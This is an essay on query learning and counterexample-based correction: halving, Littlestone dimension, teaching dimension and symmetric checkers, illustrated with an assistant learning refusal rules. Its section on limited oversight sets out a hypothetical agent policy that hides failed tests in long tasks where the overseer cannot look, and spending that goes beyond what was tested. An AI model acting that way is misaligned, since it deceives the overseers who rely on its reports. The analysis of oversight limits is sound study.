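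Suppose the checker can read only phrases of up to twenty words. If the forbidden phrase is longer, the checker never objects, and the learner sees only examples of allowed phrases. No learner can be sure of succeeding with these alone. Suppose an overseer holds back one long phrase while showing the learner all the others in turn. A learner that can handle this class must at some point conclude that the missing phrase is forbidden, because it may well be. The overseer then shows that phrase as allowed and holds back another long one, and the learner has to revise its conclusion again. If this continues, every phrase eventually appears, so the correct policy is to answer them all, but the learner never settles on that policy.

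Raising the limit to fifty words would help with forbidden phrases of up to fifty words, but the same argument would apply to longer ones, so no fixed limit makes this class learnable.

### A limit that rises with good examples

A positive-bounded checker can handle this class if the numbering runs from shorter phrases to longer ones. The learner will eventually see an allowed phrase longer than the forbidden one, and from then on the checker can search far enough to find the forbidden phrase.

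If the learner may ask about parts of its proposals, a positive-bounded checker is at least as good as a constant-bounded one for every class, although Jha and Seshia state that neither is stronger. Once a positive example at or above the fixed limit appears, the positive-bounded checker can report every error that the constant-bounded checker could. If no such example ever appears, the whole target lies below the limit, and the learner can list its members as they arrive. The class they offer as one that only the constant-bounded checker can handle consists of finitely many sets of the form "all numbers up to a cut-off". The learner can identify the target in this class from positive examples alone, by proposing every number up to the highest one it has seen.

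A positive-bounded checker fails when the errors lie beyond everything acceptable. In the cut-off example with no highest severity, suppose the assistant should answer requests with a severity of up to 700, so that it can only go wrong by answering requests above that. The checker looks only below the most severe acceptable request so far. That request is never above 700, so the checker will never find an error, even if the assistant proposes to answer everything up to a million.

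Jha and Seshia use this family to show that a positive-bounded checker can be worse than an arbitrary one, but again their learner could manage with positive examples alone, by proposing the highest severity it has seen. Jain and Kinber's version avoids this by adding the possibility that there is no cut-off and the assistant should answer everything. With an arbitrary checker, the learner first proposes to answer everything and learns from any objection that there is a cut-off. A positive-bounded checker never objects to that proposal, and positive examples alone cannot show whether there is a cut-off. The result assumes that examples can pause or repeat, as they can in Jain and Kinber's setting, because an overseer who announced that there were no more acceptable requests would reveal that a cut-off exists.

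Searching a fixed distance beyond the highest positive example doesn't help much. Jha and Seshia note that their proofs still hold after this change, with minor modifications. For example, if the possible severities are 0, 100, 200 and so on, a checker that looks 50 beyond the highest acceptable request still can't reach the next severity.

### When silence helps a forgetful learner

A positive-bounded checker can sometimes give a learner information that an arbitrary checker cannot. Jha and Seshia illustrate this with sets built from powers of 2 and 3. In one version of their family, some targets are infinite and contain every power of 2 from some point on, such as 4, 8, 16 and so on. The other targets are finite and must contain at least one number that is 3 times a power of 2, such as 6 or 12. They may also contain powers of 2.

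Suppose the target is {4, 6, 8, 16} and the learner sees 4, 8 and 16 first. It proposes all powers of 2 from 4 upwards. Its errors start at 32, beyond the largest example seen so far, so the positive-bounded checker returns no counterexample. A learner with finite memory has no reason to remember any example except 4. When 6 arrives, the learner knows that the target is finite and has to recover the examples it has forgotten.

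It can do this by asking about numbers that belong to no set in the family, such as 7, 15 and 31. The checker objects to {7} and {15}, because 16 has already appeared. It doesn't object to {31}, although 31 is certainly wrong, so the highest example so far must be 31 or less. The learner then asks about each power of 2 below 31. The checker objects to 1 and 2 but not to 4, 8 or 16, and the learner has its examples back. (Jha and Seshia use 9, 27, 81 and so on as the test numbers, but these are too far apart. If the highest example were 32, the first silence would come at 81, and the learner would wrongly include 64.)

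An arbitrary checker would object to {31}, {63} and every later test number, so the learner would not find out how far back it had to look. Jha and Seshia conclude that no finite-memory learner can learn this family with an arbitrary checker. This is wrong, because the learner need not forget its examples. A finite target cannot contain infinitely many powers of 2, so an arbitrary checker objects to the learner's first proposal. The learner then knows to start keeping a list of its examples, and the list stays finite. Jha and Seshia consider only listed classes, and Jain and Kinber prove that finite-memory learners with an arbitrary checker can learn all of those if they may make proposals from outside the class.

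The effect does occur, but only with stranger classes. Jain and Kinber use sets whose members a program can list, though no program can always tell whether a given number is a member. The learner then may not know whether its proposal already covers a new example, and so whether it can safely forget it. They construct a class of such sets that a finite-memory learner can learn with a positive-bounded checker but not with an arbitrary one, even if it is allowed finitely many mistakes in its final answer.

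With unlimited memory, a positive-bounded checker loses its advantage over an arbitrary one. The learner remembers its highest positive example and can remove everything above it from its proposal before asking the checker, which makes an arbitrary checker behave like a positive-bounded one. Jha and Seshia instead have the learner remove reported errors one at a time until the checker reports one below that example. That might never happen if there are infinitely many errors above it.

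Whether late corrections do harm also depends on the learner's memory. Jain and Kinber report that delays do no harm to a learner that remembers everything but can make some classes unlearnable for one with finite memory. By the time a correction arrives, a learner with finite memory may have discarded the examples it needs to use that correction. User reports about a deployed AI system often arrive well after the behaviour they concern.

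### What a limited search means for oversight

None of these papers applies its results to the oversight of AI, but the result on fixed limits carries over directly. Suppose an overseer can follow what an AI agent does only in tasks of up to 200 steps. Two policies behave identically in all such tasks, but one of them hides failed tests in longer tasks. The overseer will give the same reply whichever policy the agent proposes, however many rounds there are. Even in a finite class, this is true of any two policies that differ only where the overseer cannot look, whether the limit is on the number of steps, the length of an argument or the number of computers involved.

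The agent might still learn the honest policy, for example if its training favours policies that treat long and short tasks alike. The right result would then come from that preference, and the overseer's replies would provide no evidence that the agent had reached it. Demonstrations of long tasks done well would also help by ruling out policies that behave differently on those tasks. But like the allowed phrases, they could not rule out a fault in some other long task.

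A limit that rises with experience is better, but it can miss errors where the stakes may be highest. Suppose an agent may spend company money up to some amount, and testers only try purchases no larger than the largest one approved so far. They will never discover that the agent would also make purchases far above that amount, because they would have to test it on purchases that nobody would approve.

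A fixed limit is harmless if every wrong candidate fails on some small case. In the matches example, rows of one and two squares are enough to expose any wrong formula. An overseer who uses short tasks to judge how an agent will handle long ones has to assume that every wrong policy the agent could have learned also fails on some short task.

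## How many corrections the checker must supply

If the class is finite and the checker finds an error whenever there is one, the learner is certain to reach the target. But that could take one correction or a thousand, and a human checker would have to find each one. Learning theorists usually count the corrections needed in the worst case, where the target is the hardest one in the class and every counterexample is true but as unhelpful as possible.

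### Halving the candidates

In the cut-off example, the assistant must find the right cut-off between 1 and 1,024. Suppose it always proposes the lowest one still possible. It starts at 1, and the checker objects that the assistant should have answered a request of severity 2. It moves to 2, and the checker objects that it should have answered a request of severity 3. If the right cut-off is 1,024, the assistant needs 1,023 corrections.

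It does much better by proposing the middle of the remaining range. If the target is 700 and each correction eliminates as few cut-offs as possible, it proposes 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688 and 696 before it reaches 700, so it needs seven corrections. No target takes more than ten, because each correction removes at least half of the remaining cut-offs and 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10.

This is an instance of the *halving algorithm*, which *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes for any finite class of concepts. The learner keeps a list of all the concepts that fit the answers so far. For each possible request, it proposes the answer that most of the listed concepts give. If the checker objects to one of those answers, most of the listed concepts were wrong about that request, so the learner can cross off at least half the list. For a class of N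 concepts, the learner therefore needs at most log₂ N counterexamples before its proposal is correct.

Littlestone counts mistakes instead of corrections. Requests arrive one at a time, the learner answers each, and someone tells it whether it was right. The two counts match because a learner can propose its current rule and treat any counterexample as a mistake it has made. The bound therefore also applies to a deployed assistant whose users correct it, whatever they ask and in whatever order. But as Littlestone points out, the bound can't be used to predict when the mistakes will occur. Users might send the same easy request a million times before anyone sends one that the assistant gets wrong. If an assistant could need up to ten corrections and has received three in its first year, it may still need seven more.

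Worst-case counts can also be pessimistic. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (Wissmann, 2026) discusses a job interview question from Steve Ballmer of Microsoft. A player guesses a number from 1 to 100 and hears "too high" or "too low" after each wrong guess. A correct first guess wins $5, and each further guess lowers the prize by a dollar, so a player who needs seven guesses loses a dollar. An opponent who puts off choosing the number can always force a seventh guess. If the opponent instead picks a number at random and sticks to it, a good player wins 20 cents a game on average.

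For a neural network, the halving bound is finite but useless. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the bound is 16 billion corrections. The learner would also have to take a vote among all possible settings of those parameters before each proposal.

### Proposing a rule that is known to be wrong

Halving works well for the cut-offs because the majority vote among cut-offs is also a cut-off. In the single-phrase example, the majority vote is not a member of the class. Suppose first that the assistant can propose only rules that refuse exactly one of the 1,024 phrases. The checker can always reply that the refused phrase is harmless. Each reply eliminates only one rule, so the assistant could make 1,023 wrong proposals.

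If the assistant proposes the majority vote of the rules instead, it needs only one correction. For any given phrase, 1,023 of the 1,024 rules allow an answer, so the assistant proposes to refuse nothing. It knows this is wrong, because one phrase is forbidden. That phrase is the proposal's only error, so the checker's correction has to name it.

A *proper learner* may propose only rules in the class, while an *improper learner* may also propose rules outside it. Here the improper learner needs 1,022 fewer corrections, but the checker has to find the forbidden phrase instead of just inspecting the phrase that the assistant refused.

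Improper learners don't have to keep a list of concepts. Littlestone's main result is an algorithm called Winnow, which adjusts a set of weights instead. Suppose a request can have any of 1,024 features, and the assistant must learn which three are dangerous and refuse every request that has at least one of them. Winnow starts each feature with a weight of 1, and the assistant refuses a request if the weights of the request's features add up to more than 512. Winnow doubles the weights of a request's features when the assistant wrongly answers it, and sets them to zero when the assistant wrongly refuses it. As long as the correction is true, setting weights to zero never discards a dangerous feature, because an acceptable request has none.

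Winnow needs at most 62 corrections in this example. With a million features it would need at most 121, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Littlestone notes that Winnow can run as a simple neural network, and cites experiments where, with an older way of training such networks, the number of mistakes grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. The way a learner updates its weights can therefore greatly affect how many corrections it needs, even if the network and the target stay the same.

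### Which kind of learner a trained model is

A language model that can refuse any one phrase can presumably also refuse none. Refusing none is not one of the 1,024 single-phrase rules, so the model is an improper learner relative to those rules, and 1,023 wrong proposals are not inevitable. Braverman and colleagues regard model updates as naturally proper because they treat everything a fixed architecture can express as the class, which is far larger than the 1,024 rules.

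The improper learner in the example also had the advantage of knowing that exactly one phrase was forbidden. If any combination of phrases might be forbidden, there are 2^1,024 possible rules, and the checker may have to correct the assistant on every phrase separately.

The number of corrections needed in practice then depends on how the model generalises. Suppose that only phrase 600 is forbidden and the model begins by refusing nothing. If the correction changes only its answer to phrase 600, it needs no more corrections. If it also starts refusing twenty similar phrases, it may need twenty more. Two models with the same architecture could differ in this way, so knowing what a model can express is not enough to predict how many corrections it will need.

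### The Littlestone dimension

The halving algorithm gives an upper limit, and for the single-phrase rules that limit, ten, is well above the one correction they actually take. The exact worst-case count for a learner that may propose anything is the *Littlestone dimension* of the class. To find it, draw a tree of questions about single requests, in which each answer leads to another question. For a smaller version of the cut-off example, with severities and cut-offs from 1 to 4, the tree looks like this:

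```
                    Severity 3?
                 /               \
            refuse               answer
              |                     |
         Severity 2?           Severity 4?
          /       \             /       \
      refuse    answer      refuse    answer
        |          |          |          |
    cut-off 1  cut-off 2  cut-off 3  cut-off 4
```

Every path through this tree has two questions and fits some cut-off. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest tree in which all paths are equally long and each fits a concept in the class. For four cut-offs it is 2.

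A checker that has not yet settled on a target can use the tree to force that many corrections. The checker objects to whatever the learner's first proposal does with severity 3. If the proposal refused, the correct response is now "answer". The checker then moves down the right-hand branch and objects to whatever the next proposal does with severity 4. After two corrections, one cut-off is left, and both corrections are consistent with it.

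With 1,024 cut-offs, the tree starts at severity 513 and splits the remaining cut-offs evenly at each level, which gives a depth of 10. An eleventh level would need 2,048 different cut-offs at the bottom, so the Littlestone dimension is 10. In this class, the halving algorithm does as well as any learner can.

The single-phrase rules have dimension 1, however many phrases there are. If the tree starts with phrase 17, for example, and the correct answer is to refuse it, only one rule remains, so every further question has only one possible answer. The same is true for any starting phrase, so one branch always ends after the first question.

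A learner that chooses its proposals well needs at most as many corrections as the Littlestone dimension of the class. For each request, the learner separates the remaining concepts into those that would answer it and those that would refuse it, and proposes the response of the group with the higher dimension. Suppose the remaining concepts have dimension d. The two groups can't both have dimension d, because their trees could then be joined under this request to make a tree of depth d + 1. So each correction leaves the learner with a group of lower dimension, and after at most d corrections only the target remains. *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) gives the total as d + 1 because it also counts the final, correct proposal.

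This strategy sometimes beats a majority vote. In an example of Littlestone's, recast here as rules about phrases, there are eight phrases and nine possible rules. Five of the rules each forbid only one of the first five phrases. The other four all forbid phrase 6, and they also forbid phrase 7, phrase 8, both or neither. A learner that follows the majority answers phrase 6, because five of the nine rules allow it. If that is wrong, four rules remain, and choosing among them may take two more corrections, for a total of three. A learner that compares dimensions refuses phrase 6. If that is wrong, the five single-phrase rules remain and one more correction is enough. Either way, this learner never needs more than two corrections in total.

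For a proper learner, the Littlestone dimension d is only a lower limit on the number of corrections. The single-phrase rules have dimension 1 but require 1,023 corrections. Chase and Freitag give an upper limit that accounts for the restriction on what the learner may propose. Let c be the number of answers it takes, at worst, to prove that a rule the learner may not propose is outside the class. If c is at least 2, the learner needs at most c to the power of d proposals. For the single-phrase rules, c is 1,024, because proving that "refuse nothing" is outside the class requires checking every phrase. The limit is therefore 1,024 proposals, which is exactly the number needed. For the cut-offs, c is 2 and the limit is again 1,024, although 11 proposals are enough.

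A learner can avoid the high count without complete freedom in what it proposes. If it may propose "refuse nothing" as well as the 1,024 rules, c falls to 2, and so does the number of proposals. Chase and Freitag show how to extend the permitted proposals for any class so that the Littlestone dimension stays the same and c is at most d + 1.

### What a teacher would need to show

Some of these counts are high because the checker picks unhelpful errors. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) ask how many labelled examples a helpful teacher needs. For each target concept, they take the shortest list of examples that fits that concept and no other in the class. The *teaching dimension* is the length of the longest of these lists.

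A teacher needs two examples to teach a cut-off, which are the most severe acceptable request and the one just above it. A single-phrase rule needs only one, the forbidden phrase. A rectangle on a flat grid needs six, however large the grid is: two opposite corners and a point just outside each of the four sides.

The teaching dimension is at most the number of concepts minus one, because each wrong concept differs from the target on some example, and showing that example eliminates it. Adding "refuse nothing" to the 1,024 single-phrase rules produces a class of 1,025 rules that reaches this limit. If the assistant should refuse nothing, the teacher has to show it all 1,024 phrases, because each allowed phrase eliminates only one rule. Without the added rule, the teaching dimension is 1.

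Goldman and Kearns also give a lower limit on the teaching dimension, which Jha and Seshia repeat. The limit is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension divided by the base-2 logarithm of the number of concepts in the class. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is the size of the largest set of examples for which every combination of answers fits some concept in the class. If that size is v, the class must have at least 2 to the power of v concepts, so the quotient is never more than 1. The limit is correct but uninformative, because any class with two or more concepts needs at least one example.

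### What a truthful "yes" is worth

Jha and Seshia state that the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of counterexamples a synthesis procedure needs, but the single-phrase rules with "refuse nothing" added show that this is false. The teaching dimension of this class is 1,024, yet the learner never needs more than one counterexample. Because "refuse nothing" is now in the class, the learner can propose it first. If it is right, the checker says yes and the learner has needed no counterexamples. If it is wrong, the only possible counterexample is the forbidden phrase, which identifies the target.

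Their proof wrongly assumes that the examples the learner has seen must single out the target. A truthful "yes" is not an example, yet it rules out every other concept at once. Goldman and Kearns had proved the bound only for membership queries, where it holds because the learner receives only labelled examples.

The claim also becomes true for counterexamples if the checker's approval carries no information, for example when the checker reports no error but may have missed one. In this class, the overseer must then make 1,024 separate checks that a reliable "yes" to "refuse nothing" would have replaced.

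A learner can also draw conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples. In *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) use this class to argue that the teaching dimension can overstate how many examples are needed, even for teaching. A helpful teacher would show the forbidden phrase if there were one, so a learner that trusts the teacher and sees an allowed phrase instead can conclude that nothing is forbidden.

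### Why it is hard to find the shortest list

Even a checker that knows the target may find it hard to choose the fewest examples that identify it. Each example eliminates some of the wrong concepts, and the checker must find the smallest set of examples that eliminates them all. In the matches program, a row of ten squares is enough by itself, but usually no single example is.

Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest list of examples that eliminates every wrong concept is the same problem as *minimum set cover*. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The checker can come fairly close by always picking the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong concepts, which makes its list longer than the shortest one by at most a logarithmic factor. This method requires a list of the wrong concepts,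 though, and nobody has one for a large neural network.

Jha and Seshia use set cover to argue that it is NP-hard to solve a synthesis problem with the fewest queries. But their construction minimises the set of counterexamples that singles out one given target. A learner that doesn't know the target has a different problem, and it would need no counterexamples if it happened to propose the target first. Their proof therefore shows that it is hard to plan the shortest list of corrections, but not that a learner needs many corrections or that it is hard to choose good proposals.

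### A checker that says only "no"

Some overseers reject a whole model without identifying anything it did wrong, as a regulator might by refusing approval without giving a reason. Wissmann studies how this affects the number of queries a learner needs when the target is a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. The learner may ask whether the target accepts a particular string, and may propose a whole automaton, but if the proposal is wrong, the checker answers only "no". Wissmann proves that no learner can then identify the target using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the automaton. Angluin had sketched the result earlier, and Wissmann wrote the proof in Agda, a language in which a computer checks each step.

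The proof uses a variant of the single-phrase example. Suppose the target accepts exactly one string of twenty 0s and 1s. An automaton with 22 states can do this, but there are 1,048,576 such strings. The checker says "no" to every string and every proposal, and each "no" eliminates at most one possible target, so the learner may need more than a million queries. Proposing an automaton that rejects everything no longer helps, because the learner already knows it is wrong and the checker doesn't say which string it should have accepted.

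A bare "no" is much more useful if the learner can choose which part of its behaviour to ask about. Suppose the assistant in the single-phrase example answers everything, and the checker says only whether there is an error among phrases 1 to 512. The assistant then knows which half contains the forbidden phrase, and ten such questions are enough to find it. Similarly, a developer whose model has failed a review without explanation could ask for separate verdicts on different kinds of task. More generally, Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues characterise which classes can be learned with polynomially many queries, for every combination of Angluin's query types, with and without counterexamples.

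Angluin's 1987 method, L*, shows how much the missing counterexamples matter. Its learner may ask the same two kinds of question, but it receives a counterexample whenever its proposal is wrong. The learner uses its questions about single strings to find out which beginnings of a string lead to different states. Two beginnings must lead to different states if adding the same ending to both makes one string acceptable and the other unacceptable.

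Suppose that only the string 11 is acceptable. The learner asks about the empty string, 0 and 1, is told that none is acceptable, and proposes an automaton that rejects everything. The checker returns 11 as a counterexample. The learner can now distinguish the empty string from 1, because appending a 1 makes only the latter acceptable. Its next proposal has three states and wrongly accepts 011, which the checker returns as the second counterexample. This reveals a fourth state, for strings that cannot be extended to 11, and the third proposal is correct.

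Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the learner needs at most n − 1 counterexamples for a target with n states. Questions about single strings add to the total number of queries, but it remains manageable. Wissmann also proves an upper limit on the number of queries for L#, a more recent method of the same kind. For a machine with 22 states, two input symbols and counterexamples of up to 32 symbols, the limit is 1,634 queries, compared with more than a million when the checker says only "no".

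## How the choice of counterexample changes the count

The same classes are learnable whether the checker always reports the smallest error or reports any error, but the number of corrections needed may be very different. In the single-phrase example, if the assistant may propose only rules that refuse one phrase, an unhelpful checker can make it need 1,023 corrections. With other checkers that are no more truthful or thorough, it can need only one or two.

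Suppose again that the forbidden phrase is number 600 and the assistant proposes to refuse number 17, so the checker can object to its treatment of either phrase. If the checker chooses by coin toss, it will name phrase 600 half the time, and the assistant will then know which phrase is forbidden. Otherwise the assistant rules out phrase 17 and tries another, and the checker tosses again. The assistant needs about two corrections on average, even if there are a million phrases.

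If the checker always reports the lowest-numbered error and the assistant knows this, the assistant should begin by proposing phrase 1,024. If that is wrong, the forbidden phrase has a lower number, so the checker has to name it, and one correction is enough. An assistant that started at phrase 1 and worked upwards would need 599 corrections, because the lowest-numbered error would always be its own needless refusal. Starting with the last phrase works only if the assistant knows the checker's order. If the order is secret and the forbidden phrase happens to come last in it, every correction names the phrase the assistant has just refused, and the assistant needs about 500 corrections on average to find the forbidden phrase by guessing.

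These savings disappear if the checker reports only needless refusals. Each proposal refuses a single phrase, so it can contain only one such error, and picking at random or by number makes no difference. The assistant may again need 1,023 corrections. If the checker reports only harmful answers, one correction is always enough, because the only harmful answer is the one to the forbidden phrase.

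### Random errors

In *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, Angluin and Dohrn (2017) worked out how much it helps in general to choose counterexamples at random. Their checker draws counterexamples from a probability distribution that the learner knows, such as how often users send each request. For a class of n concepts, a proper learner may need on the order of n proposals in the worst case. With random counterexamples, their learner needs at most log₂ n proposals on average, which is ten for any class of 1,024 rules.

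Their method takes a lot of computation. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (Bhatia, 2018) introduces a simpler one. Bhatia's learner proposes the permitted rule that agrees most often with the majority vote, whereas the halving algorithm proposes the majority vote itself.

This works because the proposal agrees with the majority at least as often as the target does. The two rules give the same answers except on the proposal's errors, so this must also be true on those errors alone. If there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the two rules agrees with the majority on each error. The target is therefore in the minority on at least half of the errors, and a correction on any of these eliminates at least half the remaining rules. If the error is chosen at random, each correction eliminates at least a quarter of them on average.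 That gives a limit of 24 corrections for 1,024 rules, which is looser than Angluin and Dohrn's ten but grows just as slowly with the number of rules.

Bhatia also considers a careless learner, which proposes any rule that fits the answers so far. If the learner may stop once its error rate is below ε, and may fail with probability δ, the number of corrections grows no faster than (1/ε) log(n/δ). A learner needs about as many labelled examples when it studies a random sample. So a careless learner still benefits from random corrections, but it learns much less from each one than a learner that chooses informative proposals.

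Chase and Freitag replaced the number of rules with the Littlestone dimension, which can be far smaller. They show that a proper learner needs, on average, at most twice as many proposals as the dimension. Suppose the assistant works in ten languages and must refuse exactly one of 1,024 phrases in each. There are 2^100 possible rules, so Angluin and Dohrn's limit is 100 proposals. The Littlestone dimension is 10, one for each language, so Chase and Freitag's limit is 20. If the checker always chose the least helpful error, a proper learner could need 10,230 corrections.

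The proof shows that some proposal lowers the dimension by at least half a level on average, whatever the target. The next step, that the dimension falls at least half the time, does not follow, because a few large falls could produce the same average. The limit of 2d corrections on average still holds, because the learner has only d levels to lose and loses at least half a level per correction on average.

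### Symmetric checkers

Braverman and colleagues identified a property that is enough to keep the number of corrections low, and proved that it is. Random choice and lowest-number-first both have this property, but a checker of needless refusals does not.

They describe the checker's choice of error as a *counterexample generator*, written CE(h, c | history). Here h is the proposal, c is the target and the history consists of the earlier proposals. The output is an input on which h and c give different answers, or a probability distribution over such inputs. The generator is *symmetric* if swapping the proposal and the target makes no difference:

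CE(h, c | history) = CE(c, h | history)

A random choice is symmetric because rules 17 and 600 differ on the same inputs whichever of them is the target. Choosing the lowest-numbered difference is symmetric for the same reason. Braverman and colleagues class both as *order-induced* generators, which go down a list of inputs and stop at the first one where the two rules differ. A random choice uses a fresh random list each time. A checker that reports only needless refusals is not symmetric, because it names phrase 17 if the assistant proposes rule 17 and the target is rule 600, but phrase 600 if the two rules are swapped.

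They prove that for any finite class of Littlestone dimension d and any symmetric generator, some proper learner finds every target with at most 2d + 1 proposals on average. They also prove that every such class has a symmetric generator against which any learner needs at least d/2 proposals on average. The Littlestone dimension therefore determines, up to a constant factor, how many proposals a proper learner needs against the worst symmetric generator, just as it does for learners that may propose anything.

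The proof of the first part treats each round as a game. The learner picks a proposal h from the remaining rules, and an opponent picks a target c from the same rules. Payoff(h, c) is the probability that the checker's correction leaves the Littlestone dimension unchanged. The learner tries to minimize this probability. The table gives the payoffs for two of the single-phrase rules when several candidates remain.

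| Which error the checker reports | Propose 17, target is 600 | Propose 600, target is 17 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The lowest-numbered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Needless refusals only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful answers only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a symmetric generator, the sum is never more than 1:

Payoff(h, c) + Payoff(c, h) ≤ 1

To see why, take any input on which h and c differ, and split the remaining rules into those that answer it as h does and those that answer it as c does. As with the unrestricted learner, at most one of these groups can have the full dimension d. The correction leaves only the group that agrees with the target on that input, whether the target is h or c. So any given input can fail to make progress in at most one of the two cases. By symmetry, each input has the same probability in both cases, so the probabilities of making no progress in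 the two cases add up to at most 1.

If the learner knew the probabilities with which the opponent picks its target, it could draw its proposal from the same probabilities. Each pair of rules would then come up equally often in either order, so the average payoff would be at most 1/2. The real learner doesn't know these probabilities, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that it can still guarantee the same bound. In a finite game of this kind, a player who can hold the average payoff to at most 1/2 against every known strategy also has a single random strategy that does so against all of them. The learner can compute this strategy and draw its proposal from it.

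Whatever the target is, each correction then lowers the dimension with a probability of at least 1/2. Let E(k) be the most proposals the learner needs on average when the dimension is k. One proposal is enough when k is 0, because only the target remains. Otherwise the learner makes a proposal and, at worst, has an even chance of staying at k or dropping to k − 1:

E(k) ≤ 1 + ½E(k) + ½E(k − 1)

This simplifies to E(k) ≤ E(k − 1) + 2, so E(d) is at most 2d + 1. For the single-phrase rules, which have dimension 1, the limit is three proposals, or about two corrections followed by the right answer. For the 1,024 cut-offs, the limit is 21, but a learner that proposes the middle of the range needs only 11. The theorem is most useful for classes where a proper learner has no similarly efficient strategy.

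The minimax argument uses symmetry only to show that each pair of payoffs adds up to at most 1. A checker that reports only harmful answers isn't symmetric, but it meets this condition in the single-phrase example, so the bound holds for it too. An overseer needs to rule out a checker that gives an uninformative correction no matter which of two rules is right.

For the lower bound, Braverman and colleagues use the deepest tree of questions for the class. The checker works down the tree and reports the first question on which the proposal and the target differ. Suppose the target is equally likely to be any of the rules at the bottom. The proposal first differs from it at the top question half the time, at the next level a quarter of the time, and so on. On average, each correction takes the learner down at most two levels, so reaching the bottom of a tree of depth d takes at least d/2 proposals.

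### An error without the right answer

So far the assistant has had only two options, so each correction has revealed what it should have done. With more options, a checker may report only that an answer is wrong. Braverman and colleagues call this *bandit feedback*. They prove that if the checker is symmetric and there are k possible answers, the average number of proposals grows no faster than d × k × log k. For some classes, no learner can do better.

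They show this with classes like the following one. Suppose a program takes three whole numbers from 0 to 10, multiplies each by its own secret number from 0 to 10, adds the results and outputs the remainder after dividing by 11. The secret numbers are not all 0, so there are 1,330 candidate programs. The class has a Littlestone dimension of 3, and there are 11 possible outputs.

If the checker gives the correct output with every counterexample, the learner needs at most three counterexamples. Each one gives an equation in the three secret numbers. A proposal that fits the earlier equations also fits any equation that follows from them, so each new counterexample must add an independent equation. Three independent equations determine the secret numbers.

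If the checker says only that an output is wrong, the learner can rule out only the candidates that would have given the same wrong output. A random error rules out about one in eleven of the remaining candidates, so it takes about 75 such reports to get from 1,330 candidates to one. The product d × k × ln k is 79 here, which is close to that count. The limit that Braverman and colleagues prove is about a hundred times larger, so their formula is a better guide to how the count grows than to the count itself.

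A capable model that writes text doesn't treat every possible answer as equally likely, so a formula that grows with k may be more useful than the astronomical number of possible answers suggests. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how well models repair faulty answers with and without help. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests and had another model plant errors in them. One error dropped the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. The second model also wrote feedback at three levels of detail: an explanation of the fix, a description of the problem, or only a statement that the answer was wrong.

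The larger of the two main models repaired 86.3% of the planted errors when asked only to improve the answer, and 95.6% when given feedback. The smaller model went from 42.7% to 77.9%. On complaints taken from real conversations, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%. A model judged whether each repair had worked. Its verdicts matched human verdicts well for the planted errors but poorly for the real complaints, so the figures for the real complaints are much weaker evidence.

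These results concern the repair of single answers, not training, but they suggest that how much a learner loses without a correction depends on how much it already knows. The stronger model could usually work out the right answer itself, so it gained less from being told. A model may lack the knowledge to do this for the problems that matter most in oversight, where it has a wrong idea of what people want.

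### What the fast results require

Both of Braverman and colleagues' upper limits require a finite class. Suppose instead that the forbidden phrase can be any phrase on an endless list, and that the checker picks errors at random, giving the first phrase a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The Littlestone dimension is still 1, so the formula would give three proposals. But if the assistant proposes phrase 1 and the forbidden phrase is number 21, the checker has only about a one in a million chance of naming phrase 21 rather than phrase 1. The assistant can try phrases further down the list, but the forbidden one may be further down still. The average number of proposals is finite for each target, but no single upper limit holds for all targets.

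When the list of phrases is endless, a checker that reports the lowest-numbered error does no better, because there is no last phrase for the assistant to start from. The round becomes a contest to name the larger number. If the assistant knew the probabilities with which its opponent chose the target, it could nearly always name a larger number. But for any random strategy the assistant uses, some target almost always beats it, so the minimax theorem does not hold here.

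Chase, Freitag and Reyzin (2023), in *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression*, recover a bound for infinite classes by making the target random as well. If the learner knows how likely each rule is to be the target, it can begin with a finite set of rules that contains the target with high probability. If it hasn't found the target after a certain number of corrections, it moves on to a larger set. For a class whose rules can be listed, the average number of corrections then depends on the Littlestone dimension and not on the size of the class. But this average is taken over targets too, and an unlikely target may take very long to find, so the bound gives little assurance to an overseer worried about a rare and unexpected fault.

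The learner must also know how the checker picks errors, since it needs this to compute the payoffs. Braverman and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many settings and suggest studying learners that see only samples of the inputs the checker draws from. They cite a result by Grzegorz Gluch and Ruediger Urbanke for random errors from an unknown distribution. In that result, the learner can reach an error rate of ε with a number of proposals that grows only as a power of log(1/ε), but it must be allowed to propose rules outside the class.

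The learner in the theorem also needs more computation than anyone could do for a large neural network. To choose each proposal, it has to find the Littlestone dimension of many groups of rules and solve a game with one row for every remaining rule. The theorem shows that informative proposals exist, but a model trained in the ordinary way may never make them.

### A teacher who knows the answer

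The most helpful checker would choose each counterexample to end the process as soon as possible. *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm* (Kumar, Chen and Singla, 2021) compares a teacher that does this with teachers that choose counterexamples at random or choose the least informative ones.

One of their classes contains rules of the form "refuse a request if it has all of these features". With 20 possible features, there are 2^20 such rules. Suppose the learner always picks the longest list of features that fits the answers so far, so it starts by refusing only requests that have all 20. If the right rule is to refuse requests that mention both a weapon and a named person, the teacher shows the learner a request with exactly those two features. Since this request should be refused, no feature missing from it can be on the list. The longest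 list that still fits is the right one, so the learner needs only one counterexample.

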